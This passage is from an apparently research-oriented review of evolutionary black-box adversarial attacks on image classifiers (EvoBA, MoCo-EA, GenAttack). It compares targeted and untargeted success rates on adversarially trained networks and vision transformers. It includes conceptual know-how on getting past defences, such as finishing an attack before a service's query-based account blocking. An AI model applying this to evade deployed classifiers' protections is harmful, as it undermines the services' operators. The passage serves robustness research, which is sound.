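These rates don't cover EvoBA, but with its ImageNet settings, each of the 15 children in a generation is a copy of the same parent with one pixel recoloured, so a detector that compares images should find matches within the first generation, whether or not the attack is targeted. If a service blocks an account only after many suspicious queries, an untargeted attack may finish before the block, but a targeted one probably won't.

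### Current robust models

The ensemble-trained network and the image transformations date from 2017 and 2018. In 2019, Meunier and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained network, but only with untargeted attacks.

*MoCo-EA* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a recent evolutionary attack, also has no targeted version and counts any misclassification as success. Its fitness function ranks successful images above unsuccessful ones and otherwise rewards low confidence in the true label, much like EvoBA's 1 − p_y. The attack is also white-box. To combine two parents, it draws a curve between their perturbations, uses gradients to bend the curve toward higher loss for the correct class, and picks the children from points on the curve.

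To make this attack targeted, the attacker would have to change the crossover's loss as well as the fitness function and stopping test. Otherwise, the loss would keep pushing the children away from y in any direction.

Kim and colleagues tested MoCo-EA on two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, both released in 2019. On CIFAR-10, it fooled the network on 40.5% of 8,703 correctly classified images, compared with 40.3% for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On 100 ImageNet images, MoCo-EA succeeded on 47% and AutoAttack on 38%. MoCo-EA succeeded on every image when tested on ordinary networks.

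These untargeted results limit how often a targeted attack could succeed. A targeted attack has to get an image misclassified as class t, so it can't succeed on an image that can't be misclassified at all within the bound. If the strongest attacks find nearly all the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images, no targeted attack on that network could get much beyond 40% at the same bound, whatever its fitness function. If the target is chosen at random from the nine wrong classes, the rate would probably be much lower. GenAttack's 95% on the ensemble-trained network is therefore a poor predictor of targeted success rates on networks like these.

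However, the limit applies only to the L-infinity bound in the test. Alzantot and colleagues note that networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks are less robust under other measures of perturbation. EvoBA changes a few pixels drastically, so these networks might resist it less well.

Evolutionary search can fool vision transformers. Kim and colleagues' baseline was an untargeted attack using a gradient-free genetic algorithm with 30 candidates. Against an ordinary transformer, it succeeded on 83.3% of images at an L-infinity bound of about 0.016, but on only 13.3% at an L2 bound of 2. All its success rates are multiples of one in thirty, which suggests a sample of 30 images.

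*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports that its targeted attack succeeded 64.05% of the time against DeiT-Base, a transformer, with about 60 queries on average, and 93.71% of the time against DenseNet-169, a convolutional network, with about two. An attack that uses so few queries must develop most of the perturbation before querying the model, so the result is weak evidence about evolution strategies. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports that its attack beats the strongest transferred attacks on adversarially trained models too, but the attack uses an image generator and doesn't restrict the perturbation.

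A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no targeted success rate for an evolution strategy against a current robust classifier, though one may exist. Roith and colleagues also ran experiments on adversarially trained networks, so their study is a good place to look first. The usual benchmarks give researchers little reason to run targeted tests. Dong and colleagues list RobustBench and NAS-RobBench-201 as the main resources for testing the robustness of predictive models, and both report robust accuracy, which treats all wrong classes alike.
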